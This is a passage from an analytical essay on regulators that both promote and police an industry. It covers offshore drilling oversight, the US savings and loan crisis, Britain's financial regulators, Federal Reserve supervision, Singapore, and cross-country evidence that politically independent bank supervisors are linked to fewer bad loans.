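Carrigan tests Salazar's explanation against the agency's records. Safety enforcement could have conflicted with either revenue collection or leasing. Carrigan finds little sign that revenue collection weakened safety work, because Watt had kept the two far apart. The revenue staff worked mainly near Denver, while in 2008, 69% of the agency's engineers and investigators worked in Louisiana and only 5% in Colorado. Their computer systems did not fully connect, and congressional auditors found in 2008 that the offshore staff were not passing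 on corrected production figures that the revenue staff needed. If inspectors had been bending safety rules to raise revenue, they would presumably have been more careful to pass on those figures.

The budgets also count against the idea that the two sides worked together to raise revenue. After inflation, the offshore division's budget fell by 38% from 1983 to 1997, and the budget for its regulatory programme fell by 24%. The division's staff shrank from almost 1,100 to 853, while the revenue side grew from 466 people to 691. In the 1990s Congress let the agency pay for some of its offshore work from the rent on leases, but only those not yet producing oil, and fixed the amount in advance. Critics later said this gave the agency a reason to be lenient, but a division protecting this income would, if anything, have been slow to approve drilling.

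The scandals of 2008 mostly involved a revenue programme that did not inspect rigs. But until 2007, inspectors in the Lake Charles office in Louisiana had also accepted hunting trips and sports tickets. One employee said that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies, and that some had been friends with the companies' staff all their lives. Any agency that hires its inspectors from the local industry could have this problem, whatever its mandate.

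Leasing and safety, however, both belonged to the offshore division, whose staff worked closely together, so the agency had no internal barrier where it most needed one. Watt had combined the two functions to address problems with the earlier split. Before 1982 the Bureau of Land Management sold the leases and the Geological Survey supervised the drilling, and a House committee complained that this arrangement caused neglect, duplication and "turf wars". Carrigan accepts that combining the two made a conflict possible, but argues that elected politicians and the public decided which goal took priority.

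Congress encouraged deep-water drilling while paying less attention to how the Minerals Management Service (MMS) regulated it. In a 1995 law, Congress suspended royalties, the government's share of production, on many new deep-water leases. The average depth of water in which companies produced oil in the Gulf of Mexico grew by less than 4 feet a month in the five years before the law and by almost 18 feet a month in the five years after it. A 2006 law gave MMS one year to offer 8.3 million acres for lease, of which 5.8 million had been off limits. The budgets for leasing and for finding new oil grew by 3.7% a year from 1996 to 2009, while the budget for regulation grew by 2.3% a year. MMS officials testified at 21 congressional hearings that included significant discussion of offshore regulation in the agency's first 13 years, but at only one in the next 15.

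Public opinion moved in the same direction. In 1991, Americans asked by Gallup to choose between protecting the environment and economic growth favored the environment by almost four to one. By early 2010, slightly more chose growth than the environment. Carrigan concludes that MMS would have had to defy Congress, presidents and the public to put safety first, and doubts that a regulator responsible only for safety would have behaved very differently.

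This argument is persuasive about where the pressure came from, but it doesn't rule out the agency's structure as part of the problem. The division that had to meet the 2006 deadline for new leases also employed the inspectors. A separate safety bureau would still have faced pressure, but it would have had no leasing target to meet. Carrigan allows that separation might protect officials to some extent. The polls are also weaker evidence than the laws and budgets, because people can want more drilling without wanting less inspection. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to a book on regulatory capture, Moss and Carpenter combine the two explanations in their reading of Carrigan's findings: voters and legislators favoured the industry, in part by giving the agency aims that might conflict.

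The United States has now undone much of the 2010 reform. On 10 July 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order that recombined leasing and safety in a new Marine Minerals Administration (Stevenson, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, 2026). Revenue collection remains separate. The department says the merger will remove duplicate management and computer systems. The offshore industry's trade association similarly told the Associated Press that two overlapping agencies cause inconsistencies and delays (AP, *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies*, 2026). Environmental groups called the merger a return to the agency's troubled past.

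The order leaves existing safety rules in force and gives the new agency's director a year to report on steps to expand and modernise inspections, according to Mondaq's *Establishment Of The Marine Minerals Administration*. The acting director is also the acting head of the leasing bureau. In August 2026 the new agency proposed to loosen 2016 rules on exploratory drilling in the Arctic, including requirements for relief rigs and for monitoring the valves that prevent blowouts (gCaptain's *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*). The proposal carries out a presidential order on Alaskan resources that the separate bureaus would also have had to follow, so it should not be attributed to the merger.

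### What disasters leave out

People study these agencies because something went wrong or many people feared it would. Such cases can show how a promotion mandate might weaken supervision, but not how often it does, because nobody holds an inquiry into a dual-mandate agency when its industry has had no major problems. Carrigan notes that people tend to overestimate how common an event is when the examples are memorable, and that news coverage of dramatic failures makes this worse.

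A list of four failed agencies with mixed duties is weak evidence that mixing duties causes failure, because most American federal regulators have mixed duties. Of the 49 in Carrigan's data, only 11 do nothing but regulate. The other 38 also have another major task, such as making grants or running a research programme. If all 49 were equally likely to fail, almost four in five failures would still happen at agencies with mixed duties, and four failures picked at random would all come from such agencies about a third of the time.

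Agencies with no duty to promote an industry also fail. On 5 April 2010, fifteen days before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The mine's regulator, the Mine Safety and Health Administration, had no duty to promote mining. Congress had moved mine safety from the Interior Department to the Labor Department in the late 1970s, partly because Interior also promoted mineral production. The agency's own review later found that its inspectors had missed serious hazards at the mine. The worst accident at an American commercial reactor, at Three Mile Island in 1979, happened under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which did not promote nuclear power, though its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had approved the plant's construction.

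As that last example shows, a disaster may result from decisions that a different agency made ten years earlier. Likewise, a long period without one may be luck. Offshore operations in American waters spilled almost 380,000 barrels of oil from 1965 to 1970 and only about 10,000 from 1992 to 1997, when MMS was in charge. Figures like these were consistent with either good regulation or a growing risk of one enormous spill, and nobody could have told which from the spill record alone. Until 2010 most people took them as proof of good regulation.

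Reforms that follow disasters are also not independent evidence that an agency's structure was at fault. A minister who must respond within weeks can announce a reorganisation more easily than a better inspection programme, which takes years to build. Salazar announced the division of MMS while oil was still flowing into the Gulf, before any inquiry could have traced the spill to the agency's structure.

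### A comparison of 144 agencies

A fairer test would compare agencies with and without mixed duties, whether or not they had failed. Carrigan attempts this with scores from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, which the White House budget office used from 2002 to 2008 to grade nearly every federal programme. Carrigan uses only the part of each grade that measured whether a programme had met its goals. The study combines these results for 1,062 programmes into a score out of 100 for each of 144 agencies, giving more weight to better-funded programmes.

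| Type of agency | Number of agencies | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulates and has another major task | 38 | 47.9 |
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |

The 38 regulators with another task scored about 15 points below those that only regulate. This estimate is imprecise because so few agencies only regulate, and their scores ranged from 40 to 93. Carrigan's main test therefore compares the 38 with all the other agencies combined, which gives a gap of 9 points. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time if the two groups really performed equally well.

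The gap is about 9.5 points after Carrigan adjusts for each agency's funding and for how liberal or conservative experts judged it to be. It is the same size in a separate analysis that adjusts for funding and compares agencies within the same department. Agencies in one department answer to the same secretary, so the department's politics and leadership cannot easily explain the difference. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 18 points.

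These agencies scored about the same on their regulatory programmes (49.0) as on their other programmes (48.2). This does not fit the usual account of dual mandates. If other duties drew effort away from regulation, the agencies should do worse at regulating than at their other work. Agencies that spent a larger share of their money on regulation did not score noticeably better or worse either. However, the scores may not reflect the neglect that the multitask model predicts, because programme goals are likely to be measurable.

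Confusion among staff explains about 14% of the gap. In a government survey, 29% of employees at the mixed regulators strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, against 32% at other agencies. Having several kinds of programme does not seem to be the cause in itself. Carrigan tested six other kinds, such as research or competitive grants, and agencies that combined them with something else mostly did no worse. The exception was agencies that combined services provided directly by federal employees with other programmes, which did worse by about as much as the mixed regulators.

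The scores have serious limits as a measure of safety. An agency could do well by setting itself easy goals. A review of Carrigan's later book from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that a regulator might also score well while raising prices or protecting established firms from competition. Politics may have influenced the scores too. Agencies with a more conservative reputation scored higher under President George W. Bush. The difference in reputation between the Labor Department and the Interior Department corresponded to about 11 points, more than the effect of mixing duties.

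The larger problem is that Carrigan's category covers much more than promotion mandates. It includes any regulator that also runs a different kind of programme, even if that programme gives the regulated industry no help. A later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan 2018), is more relevant. It finds that agencies with more programmes perform worse, largely because they are more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or firms. Staff in that position are less certain of their agency's priorities. A regulator that must both promote and police an industry is clearly in that position, so this is probably the best statistical evidence that such mandates do harm across American government.

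Splitting these agencies might still not raise their scores. Governments may combine duties where the work is hard to divide, in which case the agencies score badly because their jobs are difficult. For example, leasing the seabed and supervising the drilling use the same geological and environmental studies.

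## What happened when bank supervisors were also told to promote finance?

From the 1930s until 1989, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board supervised American savings and loan associations (S&Ls), which took in savings and lent the money to home buyers. Congress wanted more people to own homes, so the Board also promoted the industry's expansion. It ran the industry's deposit insurance fund too, while a separate agency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), insured deposits at commercial banks.

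### Savings and loans

For decades the arrangement seemed to work. In the 45 years before 1980 only 143 S&Ls failed, costing the insurance fund $306 million, according to the FDIC chapter *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*. Then interest rates rose sharply. S&Ls earned fixed rates on old mortgages but had to pay savers the going rate or lose their deposits. The industry lost $8.7 billion in 1981 and 1982. By the end of 1982, 415 S&Ls with $220 billion in assets were insolvent if intangible assets are excluded. A national commission later estimated that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, far more than the $6.3 billion in the insurance fund.

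The Board chose to wait for interest rates to fall, and changed its rules so that S&Ls would look healthier in the meantime. It cut the capital they had to hold from 5% of insured deposits to 4% in November 1980 and to 3% in January 1982. When an S&L sold mortgages at a loss because rates had risen, the Board let it spread the loss over ten years.

The most far-reaching change concerned mergers. Suppose a failing S&L owed its depositors $100,000 and held a $100,000 mortgage that was worth only $80,000 at current interest rates. A healthy S&L that took it over could record the missing $20,000 as an asset called goodwill. From July 1982 the buyer could write off the goodwill over as long as 40 years, at $500 a year, while counting the $20,000 discount on the mortgage as income over about ten years, at $2,000 a year. The merger therefore added $1,500 a year to reported profit for a decade without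 any actual earnings. By the end of 1983, goodwill made up two-thirds of the industry's official capital. Because the Board based its enforcement on official capital, it had made it harder for itself to act against S&Ls it had reason to think were insolvent.

Congress loosened the rules too. Laws passed in 1980 and 1982 raised deposit insurance from $40,000 to $100,000 per account and let S&Ls lend developers the full appraised value of a project. The owners of an insolvent S&L now had a strong incentive to take big risks, because they would keep any gains and the insurance fund would bear most of the losses. The industry's assets grew by 56% in the three years to the end of 1985. Empire Savings, in Mesquite, Texas, grew from about $13 million to more than $300 million between 1981 and 1983, and failed in March 1984.

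Later that year the Board began to restrict growth and tighten its accounting rules. The industry, the Reagan administration and influential members of Congress all fought the crackdown. Some politicians also intervened for individual firms. The best-known case is Lincoln Savings in California, which the property developer Charles Keating controlled. In April 1987 five senators met the examiners who were investigating Lincoln. Keating had given about $1.3 million to the senators' campaigns and causes. The examiners wanted the government to seize Lincoln, but the Board, under a new chairman, took the case away from them, and the government did not seize it until April 1989. Lincoln's failure cost taxpayers roughly $3 billion.

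Most of the other delays had more to do with money. The industry lobbied hard against bills to refill the insurance fund in 1986 and 1987, and Congress provided far too little. In 1988 the fund dealt with 222 failed S&Ls mainly by giving buyers promissory notes, guarantees and tax breaks, which ultimately cost more than cash would have. The crisis cost about $160 billion, of which taxpayers paid $132 billion. Congress abolished the Board and its insurance fund in 1989. The case for promoting the industry had weakened by then, since many experts no longer thought housing needed special government help, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Rescuing the S&Ls* that February.

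Interest rates explain why so many S&Ls were insolvent in 1982, but not why the cost then rose from $25 billion to $160 billion. Rates fell in 1983 and many S&Ls became profitable again. The insurance fund's lack of money is a better explanation. Even the strictest supervisor could not have closed $220 billion worth of S&Ls with $6.3 billion, and the White House opposed spending any cash on the problem. But a supervisor can stop an insolvent lender from growing without paying to close it. The Board let such lenders grow, and its fund insured almost 500 new S&Ls between 1980 and 1986.

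The agency that insured so many new S&Ls was following the administration's free-market philosophy, although its record looks like that of an agency that wanted its industry to expand. The Comptroller of the Currency, which had no comparable duty to support housing, followed the same philosophy and was just as generous with new bank charters in those years.

The FDIC's record offers a rough comparison. It insured mutual savings banks, which, like the S&Ls, had made long-term mortgages and lost money when rates rose. The FDIC gave some of them time to recover, but it closed others and kept the rest under tight control, and their failures cost far less. The agencies also differed in other ways, which weakens this as evidence against promotion mandates. In 1984 the average examiner earned $32,505 at the FDIC and $24,775 at the Board, where the White House budget office limited pay and staffing.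 The Board's field supervisors worked for regional banks that the S&Ls owned. The comparison also comes from a history the FDIC wrote, and the FDIC's own fund came close to insolvency in the early 1990s.

The promotion mandate may have done its damage earlier and less directly. Lawmakers regarded S&Ls as providing a public service and gave them a large part in their own supervision. An industry lobbyist later admitted that the industry had helped write the supervisory law and had probably given S&Ls too much protection. The Board's small, poorly paid staff could cope with lenders that made only safe mortgages, so nobody found out how weak it was until lenders moved beyond those mortgages.

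### The light touch in Britain

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) had a much milder duty. Parliament required it to "have regard" to the competitiveness of British finance, which made competitiveness a consideration rather than a goal in itself. In October 2008 Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) collapsed, and the government put £45.5 billion into it. The FSA examined its own part in the collapse in *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011).

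The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's bank supervisor, found that its supervision had been badly designed and that politicians had encouraged the design. In May 2005 Gordon Brown, then the finance minister, promised inspection with "not just a light touch but a limited touch". The same month Tony Blair, the prime minister, suggested in a speech that the FSA was holding back business. The FSA's chairman wrote to reassure him, noting that only six people supervised HSBC, one of the world's largest banks. The team for Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) was of similar size. From 2006 the FSA also offered well-run firms a "regulatory dividend" of lighter supervision, and RBS received it twice. In 2007 RBS joined the takeover of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, which had given it little more than two folders of papers and a CD. The FSA had no formal duty to approve the purchase and did not assess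 whether its risks were acceptable.

According to the FSA, if its leaders had proposed tougher supervision before the summer of 2007, they would almost certainly have been accused of harming London's competitiveness. The FSA had an obvious motive to say this, because it was explaining its own failure. But the speeches and the letter on record show its chairman citing a small supervision team as an achievement.

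The FSA listed other causes that had little to do with competitiveness. International capital rules let RBS operate with very little capital. Under the stricter definition that regulators adopted later, its capital was about 2% of its risk-weighted assets at the end of 2007. Regulators in many countries also believed that financial innovation had made banks safer.

The FSA also had to protect consumers, and its board spent most of its time on that. Only one of the 61 major topics the board discussed from January 2006 to July 2007 related to the soundness of banks. This is unusually direct evidence of one task crowding out another, and it fits the multitask model well, since mis-selling scandals, unlike bank failures, were in the news. But the task that crowded out bank supervision was consumer protection, which few people would call promotion.

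The effect of the competitiveness duty is also hard to separate from that of political pressure, because a finance minister can demand a light touch even from a regulator that has no such duty. The duty may have made it harder for the FSA to reply that London's competitive position was outside its remit.

### A growth objective ranked below safety

In 2013 Parliament replaced the FSA with two bodies and gave neither the old competitiveness duty. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how firms treat customers and behave in markets. Parliament later brought competitiveness back in a stronger form, and since August 2023 both bodies have had a secondary objective to facilitate the international competitiveness of the British economy, particularly its financial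 sector, and its growth in the medium to long term.

"Secondary" means that the objective does not override the primary ones, such as the soundness of firms. By law, the regulators must also pursue it "subject to aligning with relevant international standards", according to the PRA's *Competitiveness and growth* (2025). The objective covers rules and general policies but not individual decisions to authorise, supervise or punish a firm, according to the FCA's *Our secondary objective*. On paper, therefore, an examiner cannot treat a bank leniently to promote growth.

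This boundary may not hold in practice. A general policy on how often to collect data or how many examiners to employ affects every examination. The Bank of England's internal review, *IEO evaluation of the PRA's approach* (2024), recommended that the PRA clarify the culture it wanted for supporting growth "across all its activity" and make sure that staff throughout the organisation understood what they had to do.

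Parliament has mainly complained that the regulators changed too little. A House of Lords committee reported in June 2025 that they were still too risk-averse, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields (2025). The committee's chair also criticised a "disproportionately high cost of compliance", according to Insurance Journal's *Regulators Are Harming UK as a Financial Center, Lords Warn* (2025). When the Lords debated the report in March 2026, Baroness Noakes, the committee's new chair, said it was still unclear whether the regulators' culture was changing deeply (Hansard's *Grand Committee* (2026)). Lord Vaux, a committee member, had some sympathy for the regulators because ministers urge them to accept more risk but, he said, would still blame them if something went wrong.

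The FCA reported in June 2026 that it had reformed capital markets rules, improved access to mortgages and cut reporting requirements, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA and PRA report on progress* (2026). The table gives some of the PRA's annual figures, from its *Accountability of the Prudential Regulation Authority* (2026).

| Measure | Previous year | 2025/26 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regular reporting templates for deposit-takers | 880 | 760 |
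| New firms' applications decided within the legal deadline | 85% | 100% |
| Staff supervising British deposit-takers | 287 | 275 |
| Main capital ratio of major banks | 15.0% | 14.7% |
| Firms agreeing that the PRA makes Britain a more attractive place to do business | 57.3% | 56.4% |

Most of these changes reduce paperwork and delay. The drop in supervisors may partly reflect a reorganisation, since the PRA's central team grew from 5 people to 43. Capital matters more for safety, and Noakes told the Lords that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had found that banks could hold one percentage point less of it. That committee is separate from the PRA, so the PRA's secondary objective may have had little to do with that finding. The PRA has resisted a proposal from the Lords to rely more on judgement and less on the international rules when setting banks' capital requirements.

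These figures would not show whether examiners had become more lenient with individual banks. Good reviews of a regulator in calm times are not reassuring either. In April 2007, a few months before the financial crisis began, Britain's National Audit Office published a favourable assessment of the FSA, and a Treasury minister said it showed that the FSA was working well.

### The Federal Reserve's other job

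A better-controlled study comes from the United States, where three federal agencies supervise banks under similar rules. The Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Comptroller of the Currency can all take formal action against a troubled bank, but only the Federal Reserve also sets interest rates. Vasso Ioannidou's *Does Monetary Policy Affect the Central Bank's Role in Bank Supervision?* (2003) uses the other two agencies as a control group to test whether setting interest rates changes how strict the Federal Reserve is with banks. The figures below come from this working paper, not the version published in a journal in 2005.

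Ioannidou collected data on 1,013 formal actions from 1990 to 1998. These were legally enforceable orders or agreements that required troubled banks to fix their problems, for example by raising capital. Ioannidou estimated how likely a bank was to receive one in a given quarter, adjusting for its capital, bad loans, earnings, size and other features, and for the state of the economy. Ioannidou then tested whether the level of interest rates made any further difference.

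For banks under the Federal Reserve, a rise in the main policy rate from its average of 5.6% to 6.6% cut the probability of a formal action by about 22%, so a 1% chance would fall to 0.78%. A different statistical model gave a fall of 17%. The same rise made almost no difference for banks under the FDIC and the Comptroller. Economic growth and unemployment affected all three agencies in much the same way, so the result is probably not just due to the Federal Reserve reacting differently to booms and recessions.

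Ioannidou suggests that the Federal Reserve may go easier on troubled banks to make up for the pressure that higher interest rates put on them, although a central bank could plausibly have done the opposite and used tough supervision to reinforce high rates. The Federal Reserve might do this to protect its reputation or to stop one bank failure from causing others. Preventing further failures could be in the public interest, and Ioannidou does not conclude that setting interest rates and supervising banks should be separated.

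About 86% of the formal actions in the study date from 1990 to 1993, when interest rates were mostly falling, so the result depends heavily on one episode. Banks also have some choice of supervisor, and those that chose the Federal Reserve may differ in ways the data don't capture. Still, the study is fairly good evidence that a second duty can change how an agency supervises.

It does not show that the change makes banks less safe. Ioannidou cites a 1995 comparison of 24 countries by Charles Goodhart and Dirk Schoenmaker, which found fewer bank failures where the central bank took part in supervision. Those central banks may have supervised better, or they may have been more willing to rescue troubled banks. After the 2008 crisis, Congress considered whether the Federal Reserve should keep supervising banks. Carrigan recounts that Congress left supervision with the Fed and created a vice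 chairman to oversee it, but moved consumer protection to a new bureau.

### Singapore

None of this evidence isolates the effect of a promotion mandate. The Bank Board was also short of money and under heavy political pressure, the FSA was distracted by consumer scandals, and the Federal Reserve's other duty is something other than promoting banks. Britain's 2023 reform comes closest, because Parliament added the duty without reorganising the regulators. But ministers were also pressing for growth, and there has been no banking crisis since then to test the result.

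Singapore is evidence that a promotion mandate alone is not enough to ruin a supervisor. The Monetary Authority of Singapore is the country's central bank and supervises its banks, insurers and markets. By law, one of its main objectives is to grow Singapore as an internationally competitive financial centre, so it is a clearer case of a dual-mandate agency than the FSA was. It is also close to politicians, since senior ministers have chaired it for decades. Singapore's three large banks came through the Asian crisis of 1997 and the global crisis of 2008 without a government rescue, although the government did guarantee all bank deposits from late 2008 to the end of 2010.

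The Authority differs from the Bank Board in several ways. It earns income from its investments and can pay its staff well, so it does not have to ask legislators for money to hire examiners. Different departments handle development and supervision, which should limit how far one draws staff from the other. It also requires local banks to hold core capital of at least 6.5% of their risk-weighted assets, above the international minimum of 4.5%. That choice suggests the Authority does not see strict rules as a handicap in attracting business.

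Singapore's politics also differ from those of the United States. It is a small country that attracts foreign firms partly through its reputation for safety, so promotion and supervision conflict less than they did for American S&Ls. The same party has governed since 1959. Its leaders have less reason than most politicians to put off a bank closure until after an election, because they expect to still be in office when the higher cost of waiting has to be paid. These explanations are plausible, but one country's record is not enough to tell which of them matters, or whether Singapore has simply been lucky.

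Its record is also weaker on money laundering than on bank failures. Money stolen from 1MDB, a Malaysian state fund, passed through banks in Singapore for years before the Authority shut down two Swiss-owned banks in 2016. In 2025 it fined nine financial institutions over another laundering case involving about S$3 billion in assets. If promotion weakens supervision in Singapore, one would expect to see it in money laundering, because laundered money brings in business and much of the harm falls on people in other countries.

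## Are banks safer where supervisors are politically independent?

Singapore's bank supervisor is close to ministers and has a good record on bank failures, but one country cannot show whether political independence usually makes banks safer. Fraccaroli and colleagues have made the most detailed cross-country comparison, first in a 2020 working paper and then in a heavily revised version published in the *Journal of Banking & Finance* in 2025. In both, they find fewer non-performing loans ("bad loans" below) where supervisors are more independent, but the effect is far smaller in the later version.

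### How the index works

Fraccaroli and colleagues read the laws governing each country's bank supervisor and scored them from 0 to 3. They also used a World Bank survey in which supervisors described their own arrangements. The table shows their scoring from a 2025 presentation.

| Question about the law | Scores 0 | Scores in between | Scores 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints the supervisor's head? | The government | Parliament 0.25; several political bodies 0.5; political and independent bodies together 0.75 | Independent bodies alone, such as the central bank |
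| Who can remove the head? | The government | As above | As above |
| How long is the head's term? | Three years or less | Four years 0.25; five 0.5; six 0.75 | More than six years |
| Must the government approve the supervisor's rules? | Yes | | No |
| Must the government approve its budget? | Yes | | No |

The average of the first three answers counts for one point, and the other two answers count for one point each. Britain scored 1.17 in 1999. It got one point because the Bank of England, then the supervisor, could make rules without the government's approval, and 0.17 for the governor's five-year term. The score rose to 2 when the FSA took over, because the FSA raised its own money from fees. It reached 2.33 in 2013, when supervision returned to the Bank of England, whose governor now had an eight-year term.

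The FSA therefore had two-thirds of the possible points in the years when ministers were urging it to regulate lightly and its chairman was reassuring the prime minister. The index does not measure informal pressure. Its weights are also debatable, since ending the government's power to approve the supervisor's budget adds a full point, while ending its power to dismiss the supervisor's head adds at most a third of a point.

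The index follows Taylor and Quintyn's categories but omits supervisory independence, meaning freedom from interference in individual cases, which is hard to judge from a statute. It also does not count a supervisor's other duties, so an agency with a promotion mandate could still score 3, and any results concern only political dependence.

### Two estimates of the effect

The 2020 version tests what happened to banks after a country made its supervisor more independent. Its main equation is:

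Y(i,c,t) = α + β·R(c,t−1) + δ·X(i,c,t−1) + η·W(c,t−1) + µ(t) + τ(c) + ψ(i) + ε(i,c,t)

Y is the percentage of its loans that bank i in country c reports as bad in year t. R is 1 if the country passed a reform the year before and 0 otherwise. X is the bank's size, costs, liquid assets and capital, and W is economic growth, growth per person, the amount of credit in the economy and inflation. The next three terms account for differences between years, countries and banks, so that a country with an unusually strict definition of a bad loan, for example, does not distort the result. α is a constant, and ε is the remaining variation. The number of interest is β, the difference in the bad-loan ratio in the year after a reform.

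Fraccaroli and colleagues estimated β at −2.8. They call this a reduction of 2.8%, but Y is a percentage, so it means 2.8 percentage points. A reform would have cut the average ratio in their data from 5.8% to 3.0%. They estimated the full equation from about 35,000 yearly observations of banks in 39 countries. The reduction was 2.2 points for each country's larger banks and 3.4 for its smaller ones. The estimate changed little when they left out the United States, or when they left out Greece and Indonesia, where banks had very high levels of bad loans.

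This is a surprisingly large effect for a single year, especially as stricter examiners tend to raise the reported ratio at first. The paper also estimates that the volatility of banks' profits fell by about 80% after a reform (a fall of 1.57 in its logarithm), which seems far too much for a change in the law to achieve so quickly.

The method may partly explain this. R goes back to 0 after one year, so banks in a country that reformed in 2003 count as unreformed from 2005 onwards. β therefore measures how unusual the year after a reform was and cannot show whether the improvement lasted. There were also only 50 to 60 reforms, with peaks in 2003 and 2011. Every bank in a country goes through the same reform and the same national events, so the 35,000 observations contain much less information than 35,000 independent observations would.

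The 2025 version replaces R with the index score. It scores 98 countries and tests more than 2,500 banks in 69 of them. According to Bank Underground, one more point on the index is associated with a 0.4 percentage point lower share of bad loans, or $40 million less in bad loans for a bank with $10 billion in loans. Moving from the bottom of the index to the top would lower the share by 1.2 percentage points, less than half of what the 2020 version attributed to an average reform. Britain's rise from 1.17 to 2.33 would lower it by a little under 0.5 percentage points.

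The smaller estimate is more believable. It covers more countries and uses every year's score, so it doesn't depend on what happened in the year after each reform. It also adjusts for more differences between countries, such as deposit insurance, restrictions on banks' activities and how much people trust one another.

Fraccaroli and colleagues also tried to test whether the link is causal by using instrumental variables. This method relies on an "instrument", something that makes supervisors more independent and affects bad loans only in that way, and uses only the differences in independence that the instrument explains. The link with bad loans held up, and in their summary for the World Bank they write that this confirms that neither reverse causation nor a missing factor is behind it. That claim is too strong, because no test can fully prove that an instrument has no other effect on bad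 loans. For example, a country may copy its neighbours' laws, but neighbours also tend to share recessions, which create bad loans directly.

### Where independence seems to help more or less

The effect was stronger where the central bank was the supervisor. Bank Underground suggests this may be because a central bank has better information about the financial system. An index of central bank independence, which mostly concerns the freedom to set interest rates, showed no significant link with bad loans.

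Independence made no significantly greater difference at state-owned banks, or at banks with politically connected board members, than at other banks. If independence works by stopping politicians from protecting their friends' banks, it should help most at those banks. The result fits better with the idea that politicians are lenient towards all banks, perhaps because they want more lending before an election.

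The evidence is weaker for crises. Bad loans rise when bank shares crash, and they rose less where supervisors were more independent. But when Fraccaroli and colleagues used a standard list of systemic banking crises instead of share crashes, the effect of independence was no longer statistically significant. Crises are also too rare for the researchers to test whether independence prevents them. This gap matters when applying the research to other industries, where a safety regulator's main purpose may be to prevent rare disasters.

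The benefit also shrinks where supervisors have very wide powers. According to the World Bank summary, independence can even backfire there, possibly because banks capture the supervisor. An index of freedom from politicians cannot detect such capture. *The Reverse Revolving Door in the Supervision of European Banks* (Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues, 2023) found, for example, that before the European Central Bank took over supervision of the euro area's large banks, banks had less capital and grew faster where former financial executives sat on the national supervisor's board.

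### Studies that point elsewhere

Some earlier research also supports independence. *Does Regulatory Governance Matter for Financial System Stability?* found sounder financial systems in countries whose regulatory agencies were better governed. Dincer and Eichengreen reported in 2013 that countries with more independent supervisors had fewer bad loans, but also less credit relative to the size of their economies.

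Barth, Caprio and Levine (2002), in *Bank Regulation and Supervision*, compared 107 countries and warned against relying heavily on official supervision of any kind. In their results, which they called tentative, banking systems did better where the rules made banks publish accurate information and gave private investors the means and the motive to discipline them.

Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine (2006) used a survey of firms in 37 countries and found more corruption in bank lending where supervisors had more power. Fraccaroli and colleagues suggest that powerful supervisors may also be more dependent on the government, which gives them wide powers so that it can use those powers itself. If so, independence would be the remedy. Another explanation is that supervisors may abuse their power for their own ends, since an official who can close a bank can also press it to lend to a friend. Independence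 would then remove one of the few restraints on that official. The later finding that independence helps less where supervisors are very powerful fits this second explanation better.

Masciandaro, Pansini and Quintyn (2013) compared how well economies withstood the 2008 crisis and found that countries with better-rated supervisory governance, a measure that included independence, did worse. Quintyn had helped to make the original case for independent supervisors.

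This result conflicts less with the other findings than it seems to. An economy can shrink because its export markets collapse, even if its own banks are well supervised. Many of the countries with well-rated supervisors were also rich and had large financial sectors, which exposed them more to a crisis that began in American mortgages. Still, the result is good evidence that independence on paper did not protect countries in the crisis, and the FSA's failure in supervising RBS is a clear example.

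The answer also depends on which outcome is measured. According to Del Angel and Richardson, when American state governors gained control over bank regulators in the early 20th century, fewer banks failed during governors' election campaigns. If researchers counted only bank failures in those months, political control would appear to have made banks safer.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as independence. The index in later work by Barth and colleagues covers whom a supervisor answers to and whether anyone can sue it. Fraccaroli and colleagues reasonably object that these questions concern accountability, since a supervisor can answer to the courts without taking orders from politicians. But when they put earlier indices of supervisory independence into their analysis, the link with bad loans disappeared, so their main result depends on one way of scoring the law.

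### Two supervisors instead of one

Another way to protect supervision is to divide it. *Supervisory Governance, Capture and Non-Performing Loans* (Fraccaroli, 2019) compares countries where the central bank supervises banks, countries where a separate agency does, and countries such as Germany and China where the two share the work. The data cover 116 countries from 1970 to 2016 but exclude the United States as a special case. Britain does not count as sharing supervision because its two regulators do different jobs.

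On its own, the choice between the three arrangements made no significant difference to bad loans. But in countries with high perceived corruption, banks had fewer bad loans where two bodies shared supervision. This fits Laffont and Martimort's argument about collusion, since a bank would have to win over both supervisors. Where corruption was low, a second supervisor brought no measurable benefit. Other economists have argued that two supervisors may act more slowly because they have to coordinate.

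Fraccaroli describes this as a correlation and does not claim causation. Countries rarely change their arrangements, which makes it less likely that a rise in bad loans led to the choice of supervisor. It also means that most of the evidence comes from comparing countries, and those that share supervision may differ in other ways. The corruption measure is also broad, covering everything from petty bribes to elite control of the state, so it may be a poor measure of banks' relations with their supervisor.

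The study may help explain why independence can backfire, because banks gain most from influencing a single powerful supervisor. Sharing supervision addresses this problem but leaves both supervisors open to pressure from the same government.

### When the law and the practice differ

The index scores laws, which can be a misleading guide to a supervisor's actual independence. Supervisors in Germany and Australia looked more independent in practice than on paper, while Turkey's looked less independent.

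Germany's supervisor, BaFin, is under the legal and technical supervision of the finance ministry, which approves its budget and internal organisation. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned in 2016 that this could let the government and industry influence BaFin indirectly, but found no evidence that the ministry had influenced BaFin's decisions about banks.

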